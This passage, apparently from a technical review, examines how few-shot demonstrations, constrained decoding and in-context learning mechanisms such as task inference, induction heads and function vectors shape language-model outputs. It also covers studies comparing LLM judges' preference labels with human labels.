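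DeepSeek was mainly concerned with how well R1 solved problems, whereas Anthropic's advice to use examples is about format, tone and structure. A developer who needs both correct solutions and a particular format could have the reasoning model solve the problem without demonstrations, then use a second call to format the answer.

Cheng and colleagues did the reverse, using R1's long solutions as demonstrations for ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The models did not start checking their own work as R1 does. A developer who wants a student model to learn such reasoning therefore probably needs a teacher that already reasons this way, rather than one that is only shown a few examples in its prompt.

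### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. In the notation of Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, a model summarises the text so far as a vector **h** and gives each possible next token tᵢ the probability

P(tᵢ) = exp(**w**ᵢ·**h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ·**h**),

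where **w**ᵢ is a learned vector for that token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A second program keeps track of how far the output has got in the required format. At each step:

1. The program finds the tokens that could come next without breaking the format.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, so that the sum runs only over the permitted ones.
3. The model picks one of the permitted tokens, and the program updates its position.

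In a yes-or-no item, for example, the only permitted values after `"Answer":` are `"yes"` and `"no"`.

With structured-output features, an output that finishes fits the format. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) used these features to test nine models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and all 180 outputs from each model parsed as JSON. An output can still break off if it reaches its length limit. A model can also repeat itself endlessly inside a text field unless the schema limits the field's length. Neveditsin and colleagues found this failure common among the small models they tested. As Verma points out, tools differ in which schema features they support, and a schema cannot express some rules that link fields, such as a count that must match the length of a list.

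Enforcing a format can introduce errors. Suppose a date field accepts either the form 2026-03-05 or the word "unknown". Without enforcement, the model writes "unknown" for 10% of items and a date for 90%, but it writes nine in ten of those dates in the form "5 March 2026". If the developer discards invalid outputs, 9 items with dates and 10 with "unknown" remain from every 100, so "unknown" rises from 10% of the dataset to 53%.

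Constrained decoding keeps all 100 items. But the model may start a date with the day, "5", which the format permits because a year can start with any digit. The program then blocks the space and month name that would come next, so the model has to continue with something like 5026-03-05, which parses but is wrong. One demonstration with a correctly formatted date would make the model more likely to start with the year, so demonstrations can be useful even when a program enforces the format.

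Researchers disagree about whether such constraints harm reasoning. Verma reports that Tam and colleagues (2024) found that format restrictions lowered reasoning performance even when parse errors were rare. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy, including on GSM8K.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the effect probably depends on what the format requires. If a schema puts the answer before the explanation, a model that does not reason beforehand must answer before doing any reasoning. Putting a reasoning field first avoids this, as does constraining only the final answer. Narasimhan's large models gained 15 and 25 percentage points in correctness when they filled in a JSON form instead of writing the database query themselves. He enforced the schema by checking outputs afterwards rather than by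 constrained decoding, so this shows only that a restrictive format can make a task easier.

### What demonstrations add to a schema

A schema often allows many outputs when the developer wants one in particular. Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which begins with a digit. Valid alternatives include `building_888_7th_avenue`, but the task does not specify which to use. Constrained decoding would ensure a valid name, though the model might choose different names for the same building in different calls. A demonstration can show the convention, but so could a written rule.

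Demonstrations can also show how adjacent labels differ. Fang and colleagues describe a rubric that scores how specific a student's goal is, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, and a goal that names the day and all five articles to read scores 2. A schema can limit the score to these three values, but it cannot explain the difference between a 1 and a 2.

In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B labelled radiology reports with 88.1% accuracy when the prompt had no examples of expressions that indicate change, 86.4% with four examples, 94.8% with eight and 93.0% with twelve. On a second task, labelling how a disease had progressed, its accuracy stayed near 96% with or without demonstrations. The paper describes few-shot prompts as consistently better, but accuracy on the first task fell with four examples.

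Base models probably still need demonstrations most. Cheng and colleagues excluded base models because in early trials they often repeated themselves or ignored instructions. The finding that demonstrations mainly affect format therefore does not cover base models like the one Self-Instruct used as a teacher, or those that generated prompts and preference labels for Constitutional AI. Constrained decoding can force a base model's output into the right structure, but the model still has to infer the task from the prompt.

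## Which parts of a demonstration matter, and what theories of in-context learning explain

A demonstration shows what typical inputs look like, which words can serve as answers, how the input and answer are laid out, and which answer belongs to this input. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) corrupted these one at a time and measured how much performance fell.

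### Spoiling one part at a time

The experiments used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of these for the two largest models. Prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations.

The researchers used each model in two ways. In the direct method, a program picks the permitted label to which the model gives the highest probability after the input. In the channel method, the program puts each permitted label before the input and picks the one that makes the input most probable. Neither method can produce an invalid answer, so none of the gains in this study can come from more answers having a valid format.

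| Change | Example from film reviews | What the change removes | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "The plot drags." → negative | Nothing | 0 |
| Random labels | "The plot drags." → positive | Correct pairing | 0–5 |
| Unrelated inputs | "Trams run every ten minutes." → negative | Typical inputs | 3–16 in three of four setups |
| Random English words as labels | "The plot drags." → lantern | The set of permitted labels | 5–16 direct, 0–2 channel |
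| Inputs alone or labels alone | "The plot drags." | The layout of pairs | About the whole gain, or more |

The random-label test keeps the inputs, the label words and the layout, and removes only the information about which label goes with which input. However, with two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the researchers also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further to use demonstrations, kept 92% of its gain on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

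Unrelated sentences from another corpus probably hurt performance because they make the demonstrations unlike the real input. Using random words as labels hurt the direct method, in which the model has to produce the label and so benefits from seeing the options. In the channel method, the program supplies the label, which would explain why performance fell so little.

The layout of the demonstrations mattered even when the sentences in them were meaningless. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its gain on classification when the prompt paired random sentences with randomly chosen permitted labels, although such a prompt contains no correct information about any film review. Removing the sentences and leaving only the labels made the results much worse.

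Four demonstrations already helped considerably, and performance rose little after eight. Min and colleagues concluded that the models could already do these tasks and that the demonstrations mainly indicated the kind of input and answer involved. The masking test by Cheng and colleagues, in which a closing phrase alone still raised scores, suggests the same for newer models.

Some effects were larger than the averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also did not test tasks in which the model writes free text. They cite work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) on demonstrations with written reasoning, where substituting the reasoning from a different problem seriously hurt performance, but wrong equations hurt it much less.

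### When correct labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published within months, varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong. In a task with two labels, this slope implies that random labels lower accuracy by about 15 points, three times the top of Min and colleagues' range.

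The slope varied across datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. It was lowest where the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, since wrong labels then had little room to lower its performance. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their results, was also less sensitive to wrong labels.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct label. They tested open models from 2023 with every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt. Wherever demonstrations worked at all, randomizing their labels almost always lowered the probability of the correct label. For the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, the average log-probability on film reviews fell by 0.51, which means that the typical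 probability shrank by a factor of about 1.7.

Accuracy may not reflect such a change because the correct label may still be the most probable. The change still matters to a developer who samples labels from the model's probabilities, or trains on the probabilities themselves, as Bai and colleagues did in Constitutional AI.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: they did not look at probabilities, used at most 16 demonstrations, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and may have included tasks on which the models did little better than guessing.

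They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other, and the model had to predict who wrote each one. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, and the larger ones were more accurate. Since the models could not have learned either person's writing style in training, they must have learned something from the pairing of message and author.

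A harsher test reverses the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative". If accuracy against the true labels falls below 50%, the model is following the demonstrations rather than the ordinary meaning of the labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while GPT-3 models fell no lower than random guessing. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below random guessing.

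Wei and colleagues concluded that small models ignore reversed labels. Kossen and colleagues disagree because their smaller models partly followed the reversed labels. However, even large models remained less certain about reversed labels than about normal ones, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap.

Small models from 2024 and 2025 also fall in between. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations of film-review sentiment. The model scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. About half of its answers followed the reversed labels, though Krishna Kumar takes the result as proof that small models cannot relearn what labels mean. The test also used a quarter as many demonstrations as Wei and colleagues used in their two-label tasks.

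One of Krishna Kumar's results fits Min and colleagues' view unusually well. When judging whether pairs of questions were paraphrases, the same model scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with correct labels and 71.6% with every label reversed, so even demonstrations that were all wrong raised its score by 31 points. Without demonstrations, it did worse than random guessing, so it had probably misjudged what the task required or heavily favoured one answer.

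### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers the best way to reconcile these findings. It distinguishes task recognition, in which the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it already knows, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new relation between inputs and labels. Random labels allow only recognition. When arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols replace the labels, the model has to learn the task, because the labels no longer reveal it.

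They tested both on 16 datasets with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, performance stayed about the same regardless of model size or prompt length. Given eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, but performance rose steeply with size. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary, correct ones.

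Both abilities develop during pretraining. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities seem to compete, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

Correct demonstrations matter more when the teacher can't already do the task. A few mistakes may do little harm if the labels are "positive" and "negative" in their usual sense, but mistakes will do more harm if the labels come from the developer's own rubric, because the teacher has to learn them from the prompt. When the rubric conflicts with the ordinary meaning of a label, a neutral name is probably safer, because Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than reversed ones.

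### Separating format from judgement

Min and colleagues ruled out format errors by scoring only permitted labels. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead let four instruction-tuned models answer freely, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, and measured how much of the gain came from format. They compared answers to the same inputs with no demonstrations and with five, and sorted each answer into one of three groups:

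- outside the label set, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed;
- in the set, but in wording that the scoring program does not recognise;
- in the set and recognisable.

Correct answers gained when outputs move into the recognisable group count as gains in label set or format. The gain in judgement, which the researchers call discrimination, is

(answers that went from wrong to right − answers that went from right to wrong) / all inputs,

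where the numerator counts only answers that were recognisable both times. In the notation of measured accuracy = V × C, the label-set and format gains come from a higher V, and the discrimination gain from a change in C.

On nine classification datasets, the label-set and format gains were positive for every model. The discrimination gain was small and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Demonstrations corrected many wrong answers but made a similar number of correct answers wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' test, LLaMA 3.1 8B similarly avoided some of its earlier arithmetic errors but made new ones.

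Replacing every demonstration label with a wrong one barely changed how many outputs were recognisable as labels, but clearly reduced how well the model distinguished between labels. A developer who checks only whether outputs parse will therefore miss a mislabelled demonstration.

For three of the four models, an instruction that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as demonstrations. With that instruction alone, both versions of GPT-3.5 always gave recognisable answers, and adding demonstrations hardly raised their accuracy.

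When models write longer text, demonstrations also influence style. Long and colleagues rewrote the summaries in their demonstrations in more formal language without changing their meaning. When one version of GPT-3.5 summarized a set of chat conversations, its word overlap with the reference summaries scored 26.4 without demonstrations, 32.3 with the original ones and 27.6 with the formal ones. About four fifths of the gain had come from matching the references' casual style.

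### Inferring which task the prompt describes

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from how models are trained. A biography tends to give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. When a prompt states that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the same inference leads the model to "Polish". In their account, the model averages over the tasks that could have produced the prompt:

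p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | task, prompt) p(task | prompt) d(task).

Demonstrations act by changing the second factor, the probability of each task given the prompt. After n demonstrations, the evidence for a rival task relative to the true one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If the demonstrations fit the true task better, r is negative and the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as n grows.

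Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples in the prompt grows. The training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on a hidden state. The true task must also differ enough from other tasks to outweigh the mismatch between the training documents and a prompt that strings together unrelated examples. Small networks that they trained on artificial documents of this kind learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples. This ability depended on the documents having such underlying tasks.

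This account explains why demonstrations with wrong labels still help, since their inputs, label words and layout are evidence about the task. It also explains how a model can pick up a format from very few demonstrations if each one fits the desired format much better than the alternatives.

In an example with invented numbers, the model gives the desired format a probability of 0.2 before any demonstrations, and each demonstration is five times as likely under this format as under the alternatives. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each demonstration multiplies them by 5, giving 1.25, 6.25 and 31.25 after one, two and three demonstrations. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.86 and 0.97.

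The same updating applies to any topic, length or tone that the demonstrations happen to share. In the earlier arithmetic example, both demonstrations took one step. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.05 that the developer wants only one-step problems, and that a third of ordinary problems take one step. Each one-step demonstration then triples the odds that the developer wants only one-step problems.

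| One-step demonstrations | Probability of the desired format | Probability of "one-step problems only" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

If all the demonstrations happen to be one-step problems, going from three to eight adds almost no information about the format but makes it seem nearly certain that the task is limited to one-step problems. Including a single two-step problem would rule out that reading. If models work roughly like this, the fifth demonstration should differ from the first four in everything except format.

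### Tests of the inference account

Real models seem to accumulate evidence more slowly than the illustration assumes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted this formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

log odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + γN^(1−α).

Here N is the number of demonstrations, b reflects the model's starting preference, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how much its growth slows. The model answered yes-or-no questions with up to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. With an added term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data.

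The illustration corresponds to α = 0. If α were 0.5 with everything else unchanged, three demonstrations would raise the probability of the desired format to only 0.80, and reaching 0.97 would take nine. The close fit is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference, because the researchers fitted averages over many prompts and other processes can also produce a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

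There is also evidence against strict Bayesian updating. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and reversed labels in different orders. The most recent demonstrations had more influence, but order would not matter if the models treated demonstrations as independent pieces of evidence. Krishna Kumar cites Falck and colleagues (2024), who also found violations of Bayesian consistency.

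Dwivedi and Soni found that proprietary models gained less from demonstrations than open ones. They argue that this confirms the inference account's prediction that models with stronger prior knowledge gain less. But a model that already scores well has little room to improve under any theory, so the result does not favour the inference account over its rivals.

A more general weakness of the account is that it can fit almost any result after the fact if researchers are free to choose the possible tasks and their starting probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues' version is more useful because its formula is fixed and can therefore turn out to be wrong.

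### Copying earlier patterns

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside the network. Current language models are mostly transformers, which contain many attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head handles repeated patterns in three steps:

1. It takes the current token, say the line break after a question.
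2. It finds an earlier place in the prompt where the same token occurred.
3. It raises the probability of whatever came next there, such as "Answer".

This mechanism could reproduce a field name after a single demonstration, without knowledge of the task. It would copy a character's name, a favourite phrase or a mistake just as easily.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gives evidence that models take their answers from those shown in the demonstrations. Liu reproduced the finding that random labels do little harm, then tried labels that excluded the right answer. Base models with up to 8 billion parameters read eight descriptions of animals, each followed by a nonsense word from a set of five, and then a description of a dog. Four models placed 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

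When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12% in all six models tested. Liu also decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The middle layers almost always favoured the right answer, so the model had apparently computed it, but later layers then replaced it.

Liu overstates the case in arguing that the nonsense-word result contradicts the inference account because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. A model could still infer a task in which every answer is one of five odd words, and Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. The experiment does establish that demonstrated answers can override meaning in small base models. Instruction tuning alone did not prevent this, although the usual chat format reduced the loss to 18 points for one instruction-tuned model.

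### Task vectors

In 2023 two groups found that a model can condense its demonstrations into a compact internal summary of the task, known as a task vector or function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find the heads that produce it:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
2. Take new prompts for the same task and shuffle the labels of the demonstrations, so that the model often fails.
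3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If the probability rises a lot, that head must carry information about the task. Averaging over prompts removes most of the details specific to any one demonstration. A model that relied on these averaged vectors should therefore follow the demonstrated task and format but rarely repeat the demonstrations' wording.

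Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads by disabling each kind in turn in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. On 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, disabling function-vector heads hurt performance much more. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt performance about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the researchers left intact the few induction heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads.

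Induction heads mattered more when in-context learning was measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Earlier studies had used this measure to argue that induction heads drive in-context learning, and Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the disagreement.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) found the same pattern in three newer models. Disabling induction heads also did more harm the further into a text the model had read. This may be relevant to teacher models that write long outputs from long prompts, although the test used web pages.

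The two kinds of head are not entirely separate. Yin and Steinhardt found that some function-vector heads start as induction heads and change later in training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue abstract patterns instead of literal ones, and whose output can serve as a function vector.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed description so far of how the parts work together. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that sorted short sentences into two classes, mostly under invented labels such as "foo" and "bar":

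1. At each label in the prompt, about twenty heads store the class of the sentence before it.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, it works out that sentence's class.
3. About ninety heads in later layers find the labels stored with the same class and copy them into the answer.

These later heads resemble induction heads, but they match by class instead of by identical token. To test this, the researchers replaced one sentence in a prompt with six demonstrations and kept its label the same. Only the sentence's class substantially affected the model's answer. A replacement from the opposite class changed the odds of the right answer about 18-fold, while one from the same class changed them by less than a tenth.

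When the labels were ordinary words with their usual meanings, this circuit carried only the part of the answer that depended on the demonstrations. The part that depended on the words' meanings came from elsewhere in the network. This split inside the network seems to correspond to Pan and colleagues' distinction between learning a task and recognising one. The circuit was also still present after instruction tuning in the model that Gao and Gao checked. But they did not study instructions or long outputs, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to a teacher that writes whole questions.

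### Learning by implicit gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Some theorists have shown that a transformer could imitate these steps while it reads a prompt, without changing its actual weights. Pan and colleagues describe this as updating an "inner model".

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the inner model predicts y = Wx and starts from W = 0. After one step at learning rate η to reduce the squared error on the demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ), its prediction for a new input x\* is

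η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x\*).

One theory is that the model weights each demonstrated answer in proportion to how similar its input is to the new input. This is plausible because an attention head can compute such a weighted sum.

In line with this, Long and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations similar to the real input improved the model's judgement, and that its answers tended to follow the labels of those demonstrations. Identifying who wrote a message also requires this kind of learning.

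The theory has trouble explaining why demonstrations with random labels improve performance over no demonstrations, as Min and colleagues found. If the labels are +1 and −1 at random, the sum averages zero and the demonstrations contribute only noise. That noise might do limited damage if the inner model starts from what pretraining taught it, which would explain why performance does not collapse, but not why it rises. The theory also gives no reason for a model to learn format faster than content. According to Kossen and colleagues, the arguments for this sort of general-purpose learning had been mostly theoretical, with little solid evidence from actual language models.

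### Which account fits format, and which fits copying

Task inference best fits how quickly models learn a format. It explains why a few demonstrations are enough, why wrong labels hardly matter for format, and why a detailed instruction can replace demonstrations, since both are evidence of what the developer wants. Induction heads could reproduce a layout just as quickly, but they don't explain why an instruction works, because it contains no earlier answer for them to continue from. Function vectors are compatible with task inference, since they may be how the network stores the inferred task.

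Induction heads, including the kind that match by class, are the explanation that best fits copying, because a mechanism that continues earlier patterns would reproduce a particular name or phrase. Task inference explains this less naturally, though it can explain why a dataset drifts towards the demonstrations' topic or length. Counts of copied material in generated datasets test this more directly than these studies of short labels.

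How a developer should fix narrow outputs depends on whether inference or copying causes them. If the cause is inference, one demonstration that breaks the accidental pattern should widen the outputs well beyond the demonstrations, whereas with copying, more varied demonstrations mostly give the model more things to copy. In Liu's experiment, using five nonsense labels instead of one spread the probability over all five, but "dog" still received almost none.

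## Comparisons of model labels with human labels

Developers can measure a judge's order consistency without human help, but they need people to judge the same responses to find out whether its labels are right. Demonstrations can make a judge much more consistent without bringing its labels closer to human judgement.

### Three demonstrations for three judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 80 pairs of similar answers to the opening questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, and measured order consistency on these pairs. They then repeated the test with three demonstrations in the prompt: one in which answer A was better, one in which answer B was better, and one tie. GPT-4 wrote the verdicts in these demonstrations.

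Order consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4, from 46.2% to 55.0% for GPT-3.5, and from 23.8% to 63.7% for Claude-v1. The table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of questions.

| Judge | Demonstrations | Consistent | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 52 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 62 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
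| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 44 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude-v1 | 0 | 19 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude-v1 | 3 | 51 | 17 | 9 | 3 |

GPT-3.5's bias moved from the first position to the second. Its format errors disappeared, while Claude-v1's rose from 1.2% to 3.8%. Each change in format errors involves only two questions and may well be due to chance.

The statistical significance of the gains in consistency depends on how many questions switched in each direction, which cannot be worked out from the totals. GPT-4 had a net gain of ten consistent questions. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tries if ten questions became consistent and none became inconsistent, but about once in 13 if 18 became consistent and eight became inconsistent. GPT-3.5's gain of seven passes the usual 5% threshold only if at most one question became inconsistent. Claude-v1's gain of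 32 is far beyond chance however many questions switched. But Zheng and colleagues tried only one set of demonstrations, and testing it on more questions would not show whether another set would work as well.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separate how often a judge contradicts itself from which position it favours. Let p be the share of comparisons in which an inconsistent judge leans towards the first response, and r the share in which it leans towards the second. Their measure of direction, called preference fairness, starts from

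r · r/(r + p) − p · p/(r + p),

which simplifies to r − p. They then rescale it so that 0 means no lean and −1 means that the judge always favours the first response. Before rescaling, demonstrations moved GPT-4 from −0.25 to +0.03, GPT-3.5 from −0.49 to +0.13 and Claude-v1 from −0.75 to −0.10. All three judges therefore leaned less towards one position, including GPT-3.5. However, a value near 0 can hide many contradictions. GPT-4 still changed its verdict on 18 of the 80 questions, but about equally often in each direction.

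### Why agreement with people did not rise

Zheng and colleagues also compared the few-shot GPT-4 judge with human labels and found that it performed about as well as the zero-shot judge. They give no figure for the few-shot judge. The zero-shot judge matched an individual person's verdict on 66% of first-turn comparisons when ties counted, compared with 81% for the majority vote of several people.

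This may be partly because the researchers recorded conflicting verdicts as a tie. Suppose that GPT-4 picks whichever answer comes first when it has no demonstrations, but answers "tie" in both orders when it has them. Its order consistency rises, but the recorded label is a tie in both cases. Some of the gain in consistency may have come from such changes, since the two answers were very similar and one demonstration showed a tie. The published totals do not separate consistent ties from consistent wins.

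The human comparison also used easier pairs. Its answers came from six models of very different ability, whereas the consistency test compared two answers from the same model. GPT-4 was already consistent on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, compared with 67.5% between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Across 15 judges and over 150,000 judgements, Shi and colleagues likewise found that the gap in quality between two responses strongly affected order consistency, while their length had little effect. Demonstrations that make a judge more consistent on near-ties will therefore change few labels in a dataset where most pairs have a clear winner.

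A judge can also be consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that order consistency was 86% on mathematics questions and 42% on writing. Yet when GPT-4 judged ten mathematics questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to solve the problem first reduced this to six, and giving it a reference solution it had written in a separate call reduced it to three. The researchers did not try demonstrations on this test, but a sample verdict on another problem cannot give the judge the solution to the problem it is grading.

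The demonstrations made each call four times as expensive and did not improve agreement with human labels, so the researchers used the zero-shot prompt for their main experiments.

### Preference labels from PaLM 2

The MT-Bench experiment evaluated chat assistants, whereas Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, wanted labels for training. They used PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, to label 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. People had already labeled these comparisons, choosing the better summary of an online post, the more helpful reply or the less harmful reply, depending on the task. For summaries, the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater had been confident.

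As in Constitutional AI, they calculated a preference from the probabilities of two option tokens. They ran every comparison in both orders, averaged the results and took the response with the higher average as the model's choice. With the short prompt, they essentially asked the model which response was better, while the detailed prompt resembled the instructions given to human raters.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
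|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

With this many comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The small falls on summaries and helpfulness with the short prompt are therefore better evidence that demonstrations did not help than that they did harm. The 2.7-point gain on harmlessness and the 7.6-point fall on summaries with eight demonstrations are harder to attribute to chance. The researchers checked that all the prompts fitted within the model's input limit, so truncation does not explain the 7.6-point fall.

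They also checked whether they had chosen a poor demonstration. In ten trials on summaries, each with a different randomly chosen demonstration, the best result was 76.1%, the same as with no demonstration. A poor choice is therefore unlikely to explain the one-demonstration result, but the trials did not test sets of two or eight.

Lee and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 could already tell what makes a good summary or a helpful reply, so demonstrations were unnecessary or distracting. This fits the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one. Demonstrations may have helped with the harmlessness prompt because its wording was confusing. The instruction was to choose the *most harmful* response, but the prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", which could suggest the opposite. Both demonstrations clear this up by giving the number of the harmful response. If this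 is why they helped, a clearer closing phrase might have worked as well. The gain disappeared when the model reasoned before choosing.

The size of the labelling model affected agreement with human labels much more than the demonstrations did. With the detailed prompt and reasoning, agreement on summaries was 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the next and 78.0% for the largest. The smallest model chose the same position when the order of the responses was swapped in 56% of comparisons, and the largest did so in 18%. In those comparisons, the largest model nearly always chose the first response shown, while the smallest nearly always chose the second.

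Small differences in agreement may matter in training. The researchers trained two summarising models that differed only in the prompt used to label the preference data. Labels from one prompt agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time, and labels from the other agreed 78.0% of the time. Neither prompt contained demonstrations. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the labels with higher agreement 59% of the time, or an estimated 55% after a correction for length.

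This is only one comparison between two models, and an intermediate measurement gave the opposite result. The reward model trained on the less accurate labels predicted human preferences better on new data (77.9% compared with 74.2%). Agreement with human labels is therefore an uncertain guide to which labels will train the better model. In the researchers' main training runs, only the harmlessness labels came from a prompt with demonstrations.

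### How demonstrations bias a label

Demonstrations show a judge which labels exist, but also how often each one occurs and which came last. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favored the most frequent label in the prompt (majority-label bias) and the labels of the last few demonstrations (recency bias).

The order of demonstrations can bias a model's labels and greatly change its accuracy. When a prompt showed three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Reordering four demonstrations could raise the model's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

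Similar biases affect a teacher that writes answers instead of choosing labels. When the same model completed factual statements after four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the prompt, but only 24.7% should have. The model overused the last demonstration's answer about twice as much as the first one's.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations, two positive and two negative. Even with balanced labels, some orders took a GPT-2 model above 90% accuracy on film reviews, while others left it near chance. In most of the failures, the model gave one label far too often.

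"Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" found no order of demonstrations that worked well across models. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models. Larger size reduced the variation on some tasks. With the 175-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 0.6 points on film reviews, but still 7.3 points on separating subjective from objective sentences.

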